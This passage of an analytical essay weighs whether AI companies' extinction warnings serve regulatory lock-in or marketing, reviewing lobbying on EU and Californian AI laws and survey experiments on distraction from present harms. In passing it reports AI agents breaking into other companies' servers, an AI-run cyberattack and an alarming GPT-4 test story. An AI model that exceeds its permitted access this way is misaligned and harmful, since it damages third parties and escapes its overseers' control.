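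Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, accused Altman, Demis Hassabis and Dario Amodei of "massive corporate lobbying" and of attempting to capture regulation of the industry, in a post that Tangermann quotes in *Godfather of AI Warns That Powerful Companies Are Seizing Control of It*. Garry Tan, who runs the start-up programme Y Combinator, made a milder charge, telling TheWrap that people who fear AI might be helping big companies without meaning to.

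These critics had commercial interests too. Andreessen, Ng and Tan invest in start-ups, and LeCun's employer was giving away open-weight models that competed with OpenAI's paid ones. Neither their interests nor OpenAI's show whether the charge is true.

Meanwhile, OpenAI was asking European officials for lighter rules. Perrigo (2023), in *OpenAI Lobbied the E.U. to Water Down AI Regulation*, obtained the European Commission's records of its dealings with the company through freedom of information requests. Drafts of the EU's AI Act placed strict duties, including transparency, traceability and human oversight, on "high risk" systems. In a seven-page paper from September 2022, OpenAI argued that GPT-3, a forerunner of ChatGPT, was not high-risk in itself, although customers could use it for high-risk purposes.

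In the paper, OpenAI asked legislators to scrap an amendment that would have classed a system as high-risk if it produced text or images that people could mistake for human work. It also wanted permission to update its models for safety reasons without waiting for a new official assessment, and exemptions for some uses in schools and workplaces, such as drafting exam questions for a teacher to check. The European Parliament's text of June 2023 left out the amendment and the earlier wording that treated general-purpose systems as inherently high-risk. Legislators had also added an exemption close to the one OpenAI wanted for systems that only assist human decisions. "They got what they asked for," Sarah Chander of the campaign group European Digital Rights told Perrigo.

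Google and Microsoft had lobbied along the same lines, arguing that the strictest duties should fall on companies that apply AI to a risky purpose. Those companies are often smaller than the ones that build the models. The change would have moved costs from large developers to small businesses, which fits the lock-in charge, but those businesses were mostly the developers' customers, not their competitors.

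The documents show that OpenAI made requests and that the text later changed to match several of them. This does not meet Carpenter and Moss's standard for capture. Two larger companies were pushing for similar changes, so OpenAI's own influence is hard to isolate, and proving capture would also require showing that the stricter draft served the public better. An OpenAI spokesperson said that policymakers had asked for the company's comments.

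The paper doesn't strictly contradict what Altman said in Washington eight months later. He wanted licences for future models with dangerous abilities, and the paper objected to heavy duties on models that OpenAI already sold. But a company gives up little by asking for strict rules on products that don't exist yet. In May 2023, Altman said that OpenAI might leave Europe if it could not comply with the European rules, then withdrew the threat. OpenAI kept its models out of the automatic high-risk class, but the final Act, which came into force in August 2024, still requires developers of general-purpose models to document them. Developers of the most powerful models must also assess risks and report incidents.

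### 2024: most large developers oppose SB 1047

California's Senate Bill 1047 was the first American bill to put binding safety duties on the developers of the largest models. State senator Scott Wiener introduced it in February 2024. One of its sponsors was the political arm of the Center for AI Safety, the organisation that published the extinction statement.

In its final form, the bill covered a model only if its training took more than 10²⁶ computing operations and cost more than $100 million. It covered a company that adapted somebody else's model only if the company spent more than $10 million doing so. Developers above these thresholds had to write and follow a safety plan, be able to shut down every copy of the model under their control, and take reasonable care to prevent "critical harms". These included mass deaths and cyberattacks on infrastructure that caused at least $500 million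 in damage. From 2026, developers also had to hire an outside auditor every year.

The bill did not require developers to get a licence before releasing a model. The state's attorney general could sue a developer that broke the rules. If the violation led to serious harm, the penalty could reach 10 per cent of the cost of the computing power used to train the model, or 30 per cent for a repeat violation. For a model that cost $100 million to train, the first penalty would be at most $10 million.

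OpenAI opposed this bill, which is not what one would expect if large developers wanted safety rules to protect their position. In a letter to Wiener in August 2024, its chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, wrote that the bill would slow innovation and drive engineers out of California, and that the federal government should set such rules. Wiener replied that the letter did not criticise a single provision. OpenAI's preference for federal rules was consistent with Altman's earlier request for a federal agency. But Congress had no comparable bill close to passing, so in practice OpenAI was arguing for no binding rule at the time.

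Google and Meta also opposed the bill. Meta mainly objected that a developer could become liable for what others did with an open-weight model after its release, which would discourage companies from publishing such models. Investors and start-ups that opposed the bill feared the same thing. A start-up that spent $1 million adapting Meta's model would have no duties under the bill, but it would lose its cheapest source of models if Meta stopped publishing them. This was the best version of the lock-in argument against SB 1047, and amendments answered only part of it. They limited the shutdown duty to copies that a developer still controlled, but the duty of reasonable care still applied to models it gave away.

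Anthropic took a middle position. In July it offered to support the bill if legislators changed it, mainly to punish developers for harm that occurred rather than for inadequate precautions beforehand. Legislators made several of the changes. In August, Amodei wrote to Governor Gavin Newsom that the amended bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs, though he was not certain, and he did not formally endorse it. Anthropic is the developer critics most often accuse of wanting strict rules, but it used its influence to weaken this bill before helping its chances. Elon Musk, whose company xAI was training models large enough to fall under the bill, supported it.

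J.D. Vance, then a senator from Ohio, made the lock-in charge at a Senate hearing in July 2024, while SB 1047 was before the state legislature. He said that the heads of companies already ahead in AI often warned of terrible dangers and demanded quick regulation, and he worried that rules made under that pressure would help those companies and not consumers. Vance was discussing federal rules, and his description fits Altman's 2023 testimony well, but not SB 1047, which OpenAI, Google and Meta all wanted to stop. He repeated the charge as vice-president at the Paris AI summit in February 2025.

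The legislature passed the bill in August 2024 and Newsom vetoed it on 29 September. His main stated objection was that it covered only the largest and most expensive models, a limit that kept it from burdening start-ups. He wrote that smaller, specialised models might turn out to be just as dangerous, and that the bill could give the public a false sense of security.

### 2025: Anthropic, the White House and SB 53

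Altman's position had changed by the time he returned to the Senate in May 2025. "We just need to keep doing the things that have worked for so long," he said, and Fortune (2025) called the testimony "worlds away" from his appearance two years earlier. The Washington Post reported that he also called requiring government approval before release "disastrous". The hearing's chairman, Ted Cruz of Texas, objected to safety rules on similar grounds. He praised the light regulation of the 1990s internet and warned against copying Europe, where he thought prior approval had held back technology companies.

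Cruz then led a push for a ten-year ban on states enforcing their own AI laws. According to the Financial Times, lobbyists for Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Meta were pressing the Senate to adopt it. Amodei argued against it in the New York Times. On 1 July 2025, the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it. The ban would have freed large and small developers alike from state rules without adding federal ones, so the lobbying for it looks like resistance to regulation rather than an attempt to burden competitors.

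Wiener tried again in California with SB 53, a less demanding bill that Newsom signed exactly a year after vetoing SB 1047. A developer with annual revenue above $500 million that has trained a model with more than 10²⁶ operations must publish a plan for handling catastrophic risks and follow it. When it releases such a model, it must also publish a report that includes a summary of its risk assessments. Smaller companies that train models of that size need only publish a shorter report. Both groups must tell the state about serious safety incidents, and the law protects employees who raise concerns. It requires no outside audit, and the maximum fine is $1 million per violation.

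Anthropic endorsed the bill three weeks before Newsom signed it. The Decoder's *Trump's AI advisor accuses Anthropic of "regulatory capture"* cites Bloomberg's observation that no other major AI company publicly supported the bill, and that OpenAI said it could "live with it" only after the bill had passed. OpenAI had asked Newsom in August to let companies satisfy the state's requirements by following European or federal arrangements. That would have cut duplicate paperwork for companies that operate worldwide.

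On 13 October 2025 Anthropic's cofounder and policy chief, Jack Clark, published an essay called *Technological Optimism and Appropriate Fear*, in which he described himself as "deeply afraid" of where AI was heading (Lee 2025, *Anthropic's AI Principles Make It a White House Target*). The next day David Sacks, a venture capitalist who was then President Trump's AI adviser, quoted Clark's post and wrote that Anthropic was "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". Sacks also called the company "principally responsible for the state regulatory frenzy that is damaging the startup ecosystem" (Pietsch 2025, *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering*).

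Clark called the attack "perplexing", The Decoder reported. He said Anthropic agreed with the administration on many things and had backed SB 53 only because Congress was not acting. He would have preferred one federal standard, with simple rules and thresholds that protected start-ups. He compared the law to labels on food and medicine, and argued that some openness now could prevent the kind of sudden, restrictive regulation that he believed had hurt the nuclear industry.

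A week later Amodei published a longer reply, pointing out that SB 53 exempts companies with revenue below $500 million from its main duties. He added that harming start-ups would hurt Anthropic because they are among its most important customers. The argument about customers is weaker than the one about the threshold, because a company can want start-ups to buy its models while hoping that none of them builds a competing one.

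The text of SB 53 gives Sacks little support. The law places no duties on a company with $20 million in revenue that builds an app on someone else's model. Its main duty is to publish plans and reports, which costs far less than training a model that needs 10²⁶ operations. Most AI bills in state legislatures at the time dealt with matters like deepfakes and automated hiring, which have little to do with Clark's fears.

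Anthropic may still have gained from the bill. It said in its endorsement that the bill would write into law practices that it and other leading developers already followed. A former congressional staffer had described to Wei and colleagues this motive for supporting a bill. But the competitors that had to change were other large developers with weaker safety reporting, not the start-ups Sacks was worried about.

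LeCun made a similar charge against Anthropic later that autumn. The company had reported that hackers used AI to run a large cyberattack with almost no human involvement, and Senator Chris Murphy responded by calling for tougher regulation. According to The Decoder, LeCun accused companies like Anthropic of using questionable studies to scare people into accepting rules that would shut out open-source competitors. SB 53 doesn't ban publishing open weights, so his accusation concerned rules Anthropic might seek later.

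### 2026: rival campaigns and rival proposals

As the 2026 election year began, AI companies and their investors were funding opposing sides of the fight over AI regulation. Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president Greg Brockman were among the backers of Leading the Future, a political fund that campaigns against state AI laws and started in August 2025 with more than $100 million in commitments. One of its first targets was Alex Bores, a New York legislator who had written a bill similar to SB 53. Meta put tens of millions of dollars into funds of its own. In February 2026 Anthropic announced a $20 million donation to Public First Action, which supports candidates who favour AI safety rules. Spending this much against each other makes it unlikely that the companies share a plan to use regulation to protect themselves from competition.

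That summer the heads of the three leading developers all asked for regulation in writing. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) compares their proposals:

- Amodei wanted a federal agency modelled on the Federal Aviation Administration, with the power to block a model's release from its first day.
- Hassabis suggested a body like FINRA, which supervises American stockbrokers with the industry's money and under federal oversight. Reviews of new models would start out voluntary and could later become a condition for selling them.
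- Altman preferred an international forum under American leadership, along the lines of the International Atomic Energy Agency. It would certify countries and companies, and those that failed would lose access to the best models and to markets.

OpenAI, Google and Anthropic all wanted outside testing before release and rules limited to the most powerful models. Axios observed that the three companies already employ the lawyers, security teams and technical staff to get through a complicated certification process, while start-ups and open-source developers would struggle. How much they would struggle depends on which models the rules cover. For example, if every model that can find serious software flaws needed a certificate, the requirement might soon apply to small companies as computing gets cheaper.

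The companies had a new reason to want formal rules. By mid-July the Trump administration had twice restricted or delayed access to new models, first Anthropic's Fable and Mythos and then OpenAI's GPT-5.6. A developer that has just spent heavily on a model would probably rather face a known test than an official who can hold up the release without one. That motive is commercial, but a developer can have it without wanting to harm competitors.

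Developers were much more divided over open-weight models. Kimi K3, a Chinese model that performed nearly as well as the best American ones, had come out with open weights. Axios' *AI's manifesto war* (2026) describes how Nvidia's chief executive Jensen Huang rallied Meta, Microsoft, Google and OpenAI to sign a letter supporting open models on 24 July. Three days later Amodei called for mandatory safety testing. He also wanted tighter controls on chips and on distillation (training one model on the answers of another), because chips and distillation help Chinese companies build strong open-weight models. He did not ask for a blanket ban on open weights.

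Amodei's July package fits the lock-in charge better than anything else a large developer has requested since 2023. Anthropic sells access to closed models, and free Chinese ones could take its customers. The controls would raise those competitors' costs and few of Anthropic's own. They also have a security purpose, which many people with no AI products to sell support. Huang's motives are equally mixed, since Nvidia loses business when the government restricts chip exports. OpenAI signed the letter even though its main products are closed. Signing was odd if OpenAI wanted to get rid of open competitors, although signing a letter takes little effort.

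In September Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier*, which proposed slowing AI progress in three steps. Outside evaluators would work inside AI companies, the companies would coordinate on how fast to advance, and governments would cooperate internationally. ANI (2026) reported in *Sam Altman, Elon Musk endorse Dario Amodei's suggestion to slow pace of AI development...* that Anthropic committed to the first step at once and that Altman promised the same for OpenAI. Embedded evaluators burden only the companies that accept them. Coordination on pace is more commercially attractive because it could work like a cartel.

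Critics renewed the lock-in charge within days. In *Behind the AI 'Extinction' Power Bid*, Ahmed (2026) accused AI firms of using unproven extinction warnings to justify restrictions on smaller rivals while seeking more influence over regulation. Harrison Rolfes, an analyst at the financial data company PitchBook, gave the Associated Press a different account, published in the Los Angeles Times as part of *Anthropic and OpenAI sound alarm on AI safety*. He thought the companies were presenting themselves as the safest bet to investors ahead of their stock market listings and to suppliers such as Nvidia and Google. "They're creating a wall or a moat within this sector," he said, with safety as the reason.

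Rolfes describes a moat that could form even if Congress does nothing. If investors and chip suppliers prefer companies with a reputation for caution, smaller developers will find it harder to get money and computing power. He gave no figures to support this. Warning that a product might kill people could also put investors off, so his reading of developers' motives remains an analyst's guess until someone compares how investors treated cautious and less cautious developers.

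Conrad Stosz used to lead the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the federal body that tests models which companies submit voluntarily, and now works for the testing organisation Transluce. He told the Associated Press that the companies were promising to set their own terms for audits and choose their own evaluators, rather than calling for more oversight by CAISI. He doubted that those evaluators could investigate thoroughly and stay independent. Transluce competes for such work and has tested models for Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, so Stosz has both direct knowledge of the problem and a stake in the outcome.

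His criticism is right about the September promises, but in the summer Amodei proposed a federal agency with real power. Anthropic has asked the government for a strict examiner and offered to pick its own if there isn't one. OpenAI has also said that companies need independent auditors if the government won't regulate.

Two Californian bills introduced in 2025 deal with who audits AI. AB 1405 would set up a state register of AI auditors and a way for people to report auditors' misconduct. SB 813, as introduced, would let the attorney general approve private organisations to certify AI models, and would give certified developers a defence against some lawsuits. Certification would be optional, but a large company could buy legal protection that a small competitor might not be able to afford. AB 1405 would do more to make audits independent and offers large developers no comparable advantage.

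On 29 September 2026 Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a voluntary accord with President Trump, who had dismissed talk of risks to humanity as a "hoax" meant to help China. The Associated Press (2026), in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*, reported that it covers internal controls, an external auditor and a committee of each company's board. No court can enforce the accord. It places no obligations on start-ups, so it creates no regulatory lock-in, though customers may come to expect the same audits from every supplier.

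Shortly before the accord, Daniel Kokotajlo, who left OpenAI in 2024 over safety concerns, complained to the Associated Press that the companies' talk was a way to "dissipate and redirect" the political will for action. The accord looks like an example of that, but it doesn't show that the companies would have fought a binding law, because the president had refused to offer them one.

### The record against two predictions

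If the lock-in charge is correct, large developers should seek binding rules that burden their rivals. A more ordinary suspicion is that they resist all binding rules, as most companies do. Up to 2025, their responses to proposed legislation fit this second view better. OpenAI lobbied for exemptions in Europe, opposed SB 1047 and did not support SB 53. Google and Meta opposed SB 1047 and, according to the Financial Times, lobbied to block state laws altogether.

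Anthropic has differed from the other developers since 2024. It weakened SB 1047 before helping it, but it endorsed SB 53 and spent money to elect politicians who want more such laws. Meta and Nvidia have opposed such laws most strongly, and both benefit when others can build on open models. OpenAI's position is the hardest to classify because it has asked for strict federal or international rules in general terms but has usually objected when a legislature wrote specific ones.

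The proposals of summer 2026 broke with the pattern, because Google DeepMind and OpenAI joined Anthropic in asking for tests with consequences. So far these proposals are essays that specify no thresholds or fees, and Altman also supported his 2023 licensing proposal when it was at that stage. Lobbying records on a bill would show whether the companies still want outside testing when others set the terms, and whether they try to extend it to competitors too small to be dangerous.

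| Episode | What large developers did | Did they seek binding rules that burden rivals? | Did they resist binding rules? |
|---|---|---|---|
| US Senate hearing, 2023 | OpenAI proposed a licence for the most capable models | Partly: a challenger would need the licence, but small developers would not | No |
| EU AI Act, 2022–23 | OpenAI, Google and Microsoft argued against strict duties on general-purpose models | Partly: costs would move to smaller companies, mostly customers | Yes |
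| SB 1047, 2024 | OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed it; Anthropic had it softened and then leaned in favour; Musk supported it | Little sign of it: the bill exempted small developers, and most large ones fought it | Mostly yes |
| Ban on state AI laws, 2025 | Google, Meta and Microsoft reportedly lobbied for it; Anthropic opposed it | No | Yes, except Anthropic |
| SB 53, 2025 | Anthropic endorsed it; OpenAI asked for other ways to comply | Barely: it may burden large rivals with weaker safety reporting | OpenAI partly; Anthropic no |
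| Proposals of summer 2026 | Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI asked for outside testing; Anthropic also wanted controls on chips and distillation | Possibly: certification could burden small developers, and Anthropic's controls target Chinese rivals | No, though Google DeepMind would start with voluntary reviews |
| White House accord, September 2026 | Six companies promised internal controls and outside audits | No: it binds nobody | Unclear: the president offered no binding rule |

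## How extinction talk could steer public debate

A warning can be worth money to an AI company even if no legislature acts on it. Talk of extinction might keep reporters from covering surveillance or copyright, or persuade a bank that a model is remarkably capable. Critics who accuse the companies of narrative control often make several claims at once: that extinction talk displaces concern about present harms, that it advertises the product, that it turns AI companies' own staff into the recognised experts, and that a small group of donors pays for it. Some people who fear extinction add that company warnings use up the political will to prevent it. Any of these claims could be true while the rest are false. The evidence on the first is by far the best, because researchers have tested it in large experiments.

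### Attention to present harms

The pause letter cited "On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots", a 2021 paper on the risks of large language models by Emily Bender, Timnit Gebru, Angelina McMillan-Major and Margaret Mitchell. The four researchers made an early version of the distraction claim in their reply to the letter, which DAIR (2023) published on 31 March. They agreed with some of the letter's recommendations, such as marking synthetic media so that people can recognise it. But they thought its talk of "powerful digital minds" drew attention away from exploited workers, mass data theft, the spread of synthetic media and the concentration of power in a few hands.

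They also described how the language itself could help companies. People who think of a chatbot as a mind with intentions may blame it for what it does, when its builders are accountable. If a chatbot invents a criminal record for somebody, a public worried about digital minds might ask how to control the machine before asking whether the company should pay damages. The four authors wanted laws that make companies disclose their training data and model designs and take responsibility for what their products produce. The pause letter's signers had also asked for liability rules, so they did not want to excuse the builders, although their main subject was future systems.

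*How “existential risk” became the AI industry’s most successful strategy* (Kayser-Bril, 2026) compares AI companies with American cigarette makers, whose executives met in New York in December 1953 and decided to answer findings about smoking by asking for more research. Kayser-Bril, head of journalism at AlgorithmWatch, a group that follows automated decision-making, argues that AI executives instead point to harms that have not happened yet, which makes the current ones look small. He bases his case on timing. American and European policy documents from 2016 and 2021 listed the risks of AI without mentioning the collapse of society. In September 2023 Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, repeated the words of the extinction statement and, a few seconds later, praised the voluntary rules that AI companies had designed in the United States. She later pushed to weaken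 much of the AI Act. Kayser-Bril doubts that the companies planned this in a secret meeting and thinks it more likely that they saw how well the story worked and kept telling it.

Other explanations fit the same order of events. OpenAI was already asking European officials for lighter duties in September 2022, eight months before the extinction statement, arguing that GPT-3 was not high-risk. Talk of extinction would have undermined that argument. The documents from 2016 and 2021 suggest that officials later added a risk to their list rather than removed one.

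Sarah Shoker, who used to lead OpenAI's geopolitics team, revived the claim in September 2026, when she was quoted in an Associated Press article carried by the Los Angeles Times. She said people were again talking about existential risk while giving less priority to dangers that exist today. She gave the example of military AI, saying "these systems are already used to kill people." She thought Silicon Valley was more comfortable with talk of existential risk than with a debate about data centres, hacking or surveillance.

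*Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) asks whether extinction talk caused the effects that critics attribute to it, and whether those effects then drew attention away from current harms. Critics say, for instance, that extinction talk brought hype and investment into AI, but ChatGPT is a simpler explanation because it could have caused both the investment and the alarm. The paper grants that a warning could distract people if it is very abstract, concerns only systems that do not exist, and plays down current harms. The pause letter came closer to that description than the warnings of September 2026, which followed real break-ins by AI agents.

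Calling extinction warnings a "distraction" also implies a judgement about what deserves attention. In June 2023 a *Nature* editorial urged people to stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today. The philosophical reply *Big bang, low bar* argues that the bigger a possible catastrophe is, the less likely it has to be before people should take it seriously. Whether the warnings are a distraction therefore depends partly on whether the danger is real. An experiment can test whether hearing about extinction makes people care less about other harms, but it can't settle which risks deserve attention.

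### What Hoes and Gilardi measured

In *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, the political scientists Hoes and Gilardi (2025) report on three online experiments they ran with 10,800 participants between February and June 2024. The first had 3,000 Americans, the second 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and the third 4,800 Americans. Hoes and Gilardi recruited them through Prolific, a website where people take surveys for pay, and balanced the samples for gender and ideology. Nobody took part twice.

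Hoes and Gilardi randomly assigned each participant to one of four groups. Three groups each read five news headlines with their opening lines. One group read about AI as a threat to humanity's existence, another about immediate harms such as bias and misinformation, and the third about AI's benefits. The fourth group read nothing. The headlines were real, but Hoes and Gilardi had ChatGPT rewrite them in the style of the New York Times so that they would differ in topic but not in writing quality or tone.

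Participants then rated statements about existential risks, immediate risks and benefits. In the first experiment, they rated AI's *capability*, meaning how likely they thought AI was to cause the problem or be capable of causing it. Hoes and Gilardi realised that this question combined several things, so in the second experiment they asked separately about *likelihood* (whether the outcome would occur within ten years) and *impact* (how significant it would be if it did). They used all three questions in the third experiment.

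The table shows how much the extinction headlines changed the average rating. A P-value is the probability of seeing a difference at least that large if the headlines had no effect. Hoes and Gilardi registered 69 hypotheses in advance. With that many tests, three or four would pass the usual 5 per cent threshold by chance alone, so they also calculated stricter, adjusted P-values.

| What participants rated | Experiment | Change in average rating | P-value | Adjusted P-value |
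|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential risks (1 to 5) | First | +0.28 | below 0.005 | below 0.005 |
| | Third | +0.25 | below 0.005 | 0.01 |
| The same (1 to 10) | Third | +0.31 | 0.04 | 0.25 |
| AI's capability to cause immediate risks (1 to 5) | First | +0.18 | below 0.005 | below 0.005 |
| | Third | +0.12 | 0.02 | 0.22 |
| The same (1 to 10) | Third | +0.14 | 0.27 | 0.56 |
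| Likelihood of immediate risks (1 to 10) | Second | +0.36 | 0.03 | 0.37 |
| | Third | +0.07 | 0.59 | 0.71 |
| Impact of immediate risks (1 to 10) | Second | −0.42 | below 0.005 | 0.051 |
| | Third | +0.11 | 0.45 | 0.67 |

The headlines made people somewhat more inclined to think that AI could cause a catastrophe. Their average rating rose by 0.28 on a five-point scale, equivalent to 28 in every hundred people moving up one point. If the distraction claim were true of individuals, the ratings of immediate risks should have gone down. Six of the seven went up, although only one increase remained significant after the adjustment. *Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes* cites the study for the view that worrying about one AI risk tends to make people worry more about others. The increase in the first experiment fits that view, but the later experiments' results are too uncertain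 to support it.

The result that best supports the critics is the drop of 0.42 in the second experiment. People who had just read about extinction thought that bias or job losses would matter a little less if they happened, perhaps because those harms seemed small by comparison. The drop narrowly missed significance after adjustment and did not reappear in the third experiment. But the third experiment had no British participants, and each person rated every statement, while participants in the second had rated only one of each kind. A small effect in some settings remains possible. The P-values reported for the third experiment imply that it could have missed a fall of up to about 0.2 points on the ten-point scales, but probably not a much larger one.

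In every group of the third experiment, participants thought AI was more capable of causing immediate harms than existential ones, and more likely to do so. Reading five headlines about extinction did not come close to reversing that order. Participants rated the impact of the two kinds of harm about equally.

Someone can rate both extinction and deepfakes nine out of ten, so ratings don't show which would get that person's limited time or money. Hoes and Gilardi also asked participants to rank risks, to say how important other social issues were and, in the second experiment, whether they supported rules for AI. Those questions are closer to a choice between causes, but the article presents results only for the three kinds of rating. The experiments also measured the effect of five headlines, not three years of coverage, and all took place before the summer of 2026, when AI agents' break-ins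 were in the news. In the University of Zurich's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios*, Hoes described the result carefully, saying that the discussion of long-term risks was "not automatically occurring at the expense of alertness to present problems".

### Newspapers, legislatures and grants

Shoker and Kayser-Bril complained about what people discuss in public, which a survey experiment can't measure. Newspaper front pages and legislative hearings have limited room, and extinction could fill them even if every reader stayed as worried about deepfakes as before. The review *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) makes the same distinction, counting Hoes and Gilardi's result against a simple version of the distraction claim but leaving open what happens to funding, expertise, institutions' agendas and regulators' attention. It also cites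 Domínguez Hernández and colleagues, who argue that influential governance agendas can hide documented harms.

Studies of news coverage give some idea of the press's agenda. *Global Perspectives of AI Risks and Harms* (2025) examined reporting in 27 countries and found that outlets wrote most about societal risks, followed by legal and rights-related risks, cognitive risks and content safety. Existential risks came fifth, "a small but not entirely insignificant part" of the reporting, and environmental risks came sixth. *Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media* (2025) found that misinformation appeared in 21.6 per cent of articles reporting AI risks in left-leaning American outlets and 20.8 per cent in right-leaning ones. AI system safety and failures, the category that would best fit a loss of human control, was among those with low coverage.

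These figures make it hard to believe that extinction dominated the news by early 2025. They are weaker evidence on whether it displaced other topics, because reporters might have written even more about discrimination if nobody had mentioned extinction. Checking that would require counting articles month by month before and after the spring of 2023. The ranking also supports the critics on one small point, since environmental harm, which they often say people neglect, received less coverage than extinction did. Neither study covers September 2026, when Shoker made her remark.

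Governments continued to address present harms after the 2023 warnings. President Biden's executive order of October 2023 dealt with bias, fraud, privacy and lost jobs, and most American state bills on AI two years later still concerned present harms. In Britain, a House of Lords committee called the apocalyptic fears exaggerated and said they must not distract policymakers from problems such as cyberattacks and child abuse material, according to *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition*. The committee still thought catastrophic risks could not be ruled out.

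The critics' best example is the AI Safety Summit that the British government held in November 2023. Three of its four roundtables on risk dealt with subjects related to extinction, and the fourth covered democracy, human rights and fairness. The organisers said existing national and international bodies were better placed to handle present harms. That division of labour is reasonable if those bodies act, but the prime ministers and chief executives at the summit still spent most of their discussions of risk on subjects related to extinction.

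Grants for work on AI's present harms grew at the time when critics expected them to dry up. In 2021 the Ford Foundation gave the Algorithmic Justice League, which campaigns against biased AI, $570,000 over five years. In August 2023, three months after the extinction statement, it gave the same group $1.33 million over three years, nearly four times as much per year. Ford's grants to DAIR rose from about $333,000 a year to $550,000. In November 2023, ten American foundations promised more than $200 million for work on AI's present harms. Foundations often decide on grants many months ahead, so the 2023 grants may reflect priorities from before the warnings.

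### Danger as a selling point

The claim that extinction warnings work as marketing would need separate evidence that customers or investors take them as a sign of a powerful product, and that this attracts more business than is lost to fear. A critic who says a company issues warnings to attract business also needs evidence of that motive.

In 2021 the historian of technology Lee Vinsel gave the name "criti-hype" to criticism that accepts a company's boasts about its technology but changes the tone from hopeful to alarmed. Belshaw's *Criti-hype, a term I find both absurd and ugly-cute, like a pug* connects the idea with Cory Doctorow's joke about the "mind-control ray" that Mark Zuckerberg keeps selling to investors. If Meta tells advertisers that it can make people buy almost anything, a critic who warns the public that Meta can control minds is repeating its sales pitch. Vinsel was mainly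 criticising critics, but Vice's *Big Tech Wants You to Think AI Will Kill Us All* applied his idea to the companies, suggesting that people who say a technology could ruin us all are usually selling something.

*Why Do We Tell Ourselves Scary Stories About AI?* (Quanta Magazine, 2026) examines an alarming story about how GPT-4 behaved in a test. The story comes from OpenAI's system card for GPT-4, a document that describes how the company tested the model, and the historian Yuval Noah Harari has retold it to large audiences. The system card leaves out the prompts and the help that human testers gave the model. Quanta asks why a company would volunteer a story that makes its product sound scarier than it is, and suggests that this may be "the best advertising money can't buy". The omission is real, but the advertising motive is the magazine's guess, and careless summarizing could also explain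 what was left out.

In April 2026 the accusation came from inside the industry. Anthropic had said its model Mythos was too good at finding security flaws to release to the public, and gave access only to selected organisations that would use it to repair their own systems. Sam Altman accused Anthropic of using fear to market the model, according to Neowin's *Sam Altman says Anthropic's using fear-based marketing to promote Mythos*. HotNews.ro's *Sam Altman compară modelul Mythos cu aruncarea unei bombe* reported that he compared Anthropic to somebody who has built a bomb and offers to sell you a shelter for $100 million, but only if he picks you as a customer. He also said some people had long wanted to keep AI in the hands of a small group, and that fear was probably the best way to justify it.

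Olson (2026), in *AI’s White Collar Wipeout Is All Part of the Hype*, recalled Altman's own remark in 2023 that "we face existential risk", and called fear "the ultimate sales pitch". She thought that such warnings had gone out of fashion by April 2026 and that executives now preferred to frighten people about their jobs. Altman's accusation, which was about a competitor's product, is also less sweeping than it sounds. He accepted that some of the safety concerns were legitimate and that some very dangerous models would need a different kind of release.

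Platformer's *Why Anthropic’s new model has cybersecurity experts rattled* complicates the comparison of Anthropic to a seller of bomb shelters. Anthropic was giving organisations including Apple, Google, Microsoft and Cisco $100 million worth of free use of Mythos, and donating another $4 million to open-source security work. The free use may well be a way to attract paying customers later. But engineers at these companies could test whether the model was as good as Anthropic claimed, so exaggerating would soon have made Anthropic look foolish.

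The ability to find security flaws makes a model both dangerous and valuable, because attackers and defenders both need it. A warning about Mythos therefore almost has to double as an advertisement, whatever Anthropic intended. A warning about extinction is different because it doesn't describe anything a customer wants. To see it as a reason to buy, a hospital or bank would have to assume that a model which might one day escape human control must also be good at office work, and it might just as easily decide to buy from another company. Marketing is therefore a more plausible explanation for warnings about a particular ability in a particular product than for warnings that AI might kill everyone.

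In September 2026, critics focused on investors, who may reason differently from customers. Mint's *AI doomsaying* argued that the companies wanted their enormous stock market listings to sell out, had few examples of AI bringing businesses quick returns, and knew that bad news gets more attention than good. Marx (2026), in *Big AI Wants You to Believe It Could Destroy the World*, likewise held that stories of rogue agents attract press coverage and impress investors. Both infer the motive from the timing. But some of the same executives had signed the extinction statement in May 2023, long before these listings, and agents that break into another company's servers bring embarrassment and legal risk as well as suggesting that the technology is powerful. Jensen Huang, whose company Nvidia sells chips to most of the industry, thinks alarm is bad for business. The Los Angeles Times reported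 that he told Trump, in a phone call Huang took onstage, that there had been too much of it.

The Montreal AI Ethics Institute published an article with a version of the charge in which talk of danger works like "fear, uncertainty and doubt", a sales tactic named in the 1970s, and helps keep regulators away. IBM's salesmen used the tactic to make customers nervous about competitors' machines, whereas AI companies spread fear about a technology they sell themselves. The article's claim about regulators is also the reverse of the lock-in charge. A company could want strict rules in one year and none in another, but a critic who uses both accounts has to say in advance which one applies. Otherwise, a new law and the lack of one would both count as proof.

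Hoes and Gilardi came close to testing the marketing claim. Their second experiment asked participants how powerful they thought AI was, but the article does not report the answers. Extinction headlines did strengthen people's belief that AI could cause a catastrophe. That belief goes some way towards seeing AI as powerful, but it does not show that people would pay for it. A better test would show business buyers or investors the same product with and without a warning from its maker, and ask how much they would pay for it.

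### Who counts as an expert

When Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September 2026, journalists spent weeks on what a 27-year-old researcher thought about the end of humanity. Ball, in *We're all going to die, but not from AI*, complained that hardly anyone asked where such claims came from. The assumption, he wrote, was that "since these are the people making the technology, surely they know best". He quoted the linguist Emily Bender, who co-wrote the Stochastic Parrots paper and lamented "how expertise is being constructed in this news cycle". Ball argued that the companies have long promoted a myth of brilliant men whose creations are beyond the rest of us, and that extinction warnings strengthen it by implying that only a genius could build something so dangerous.

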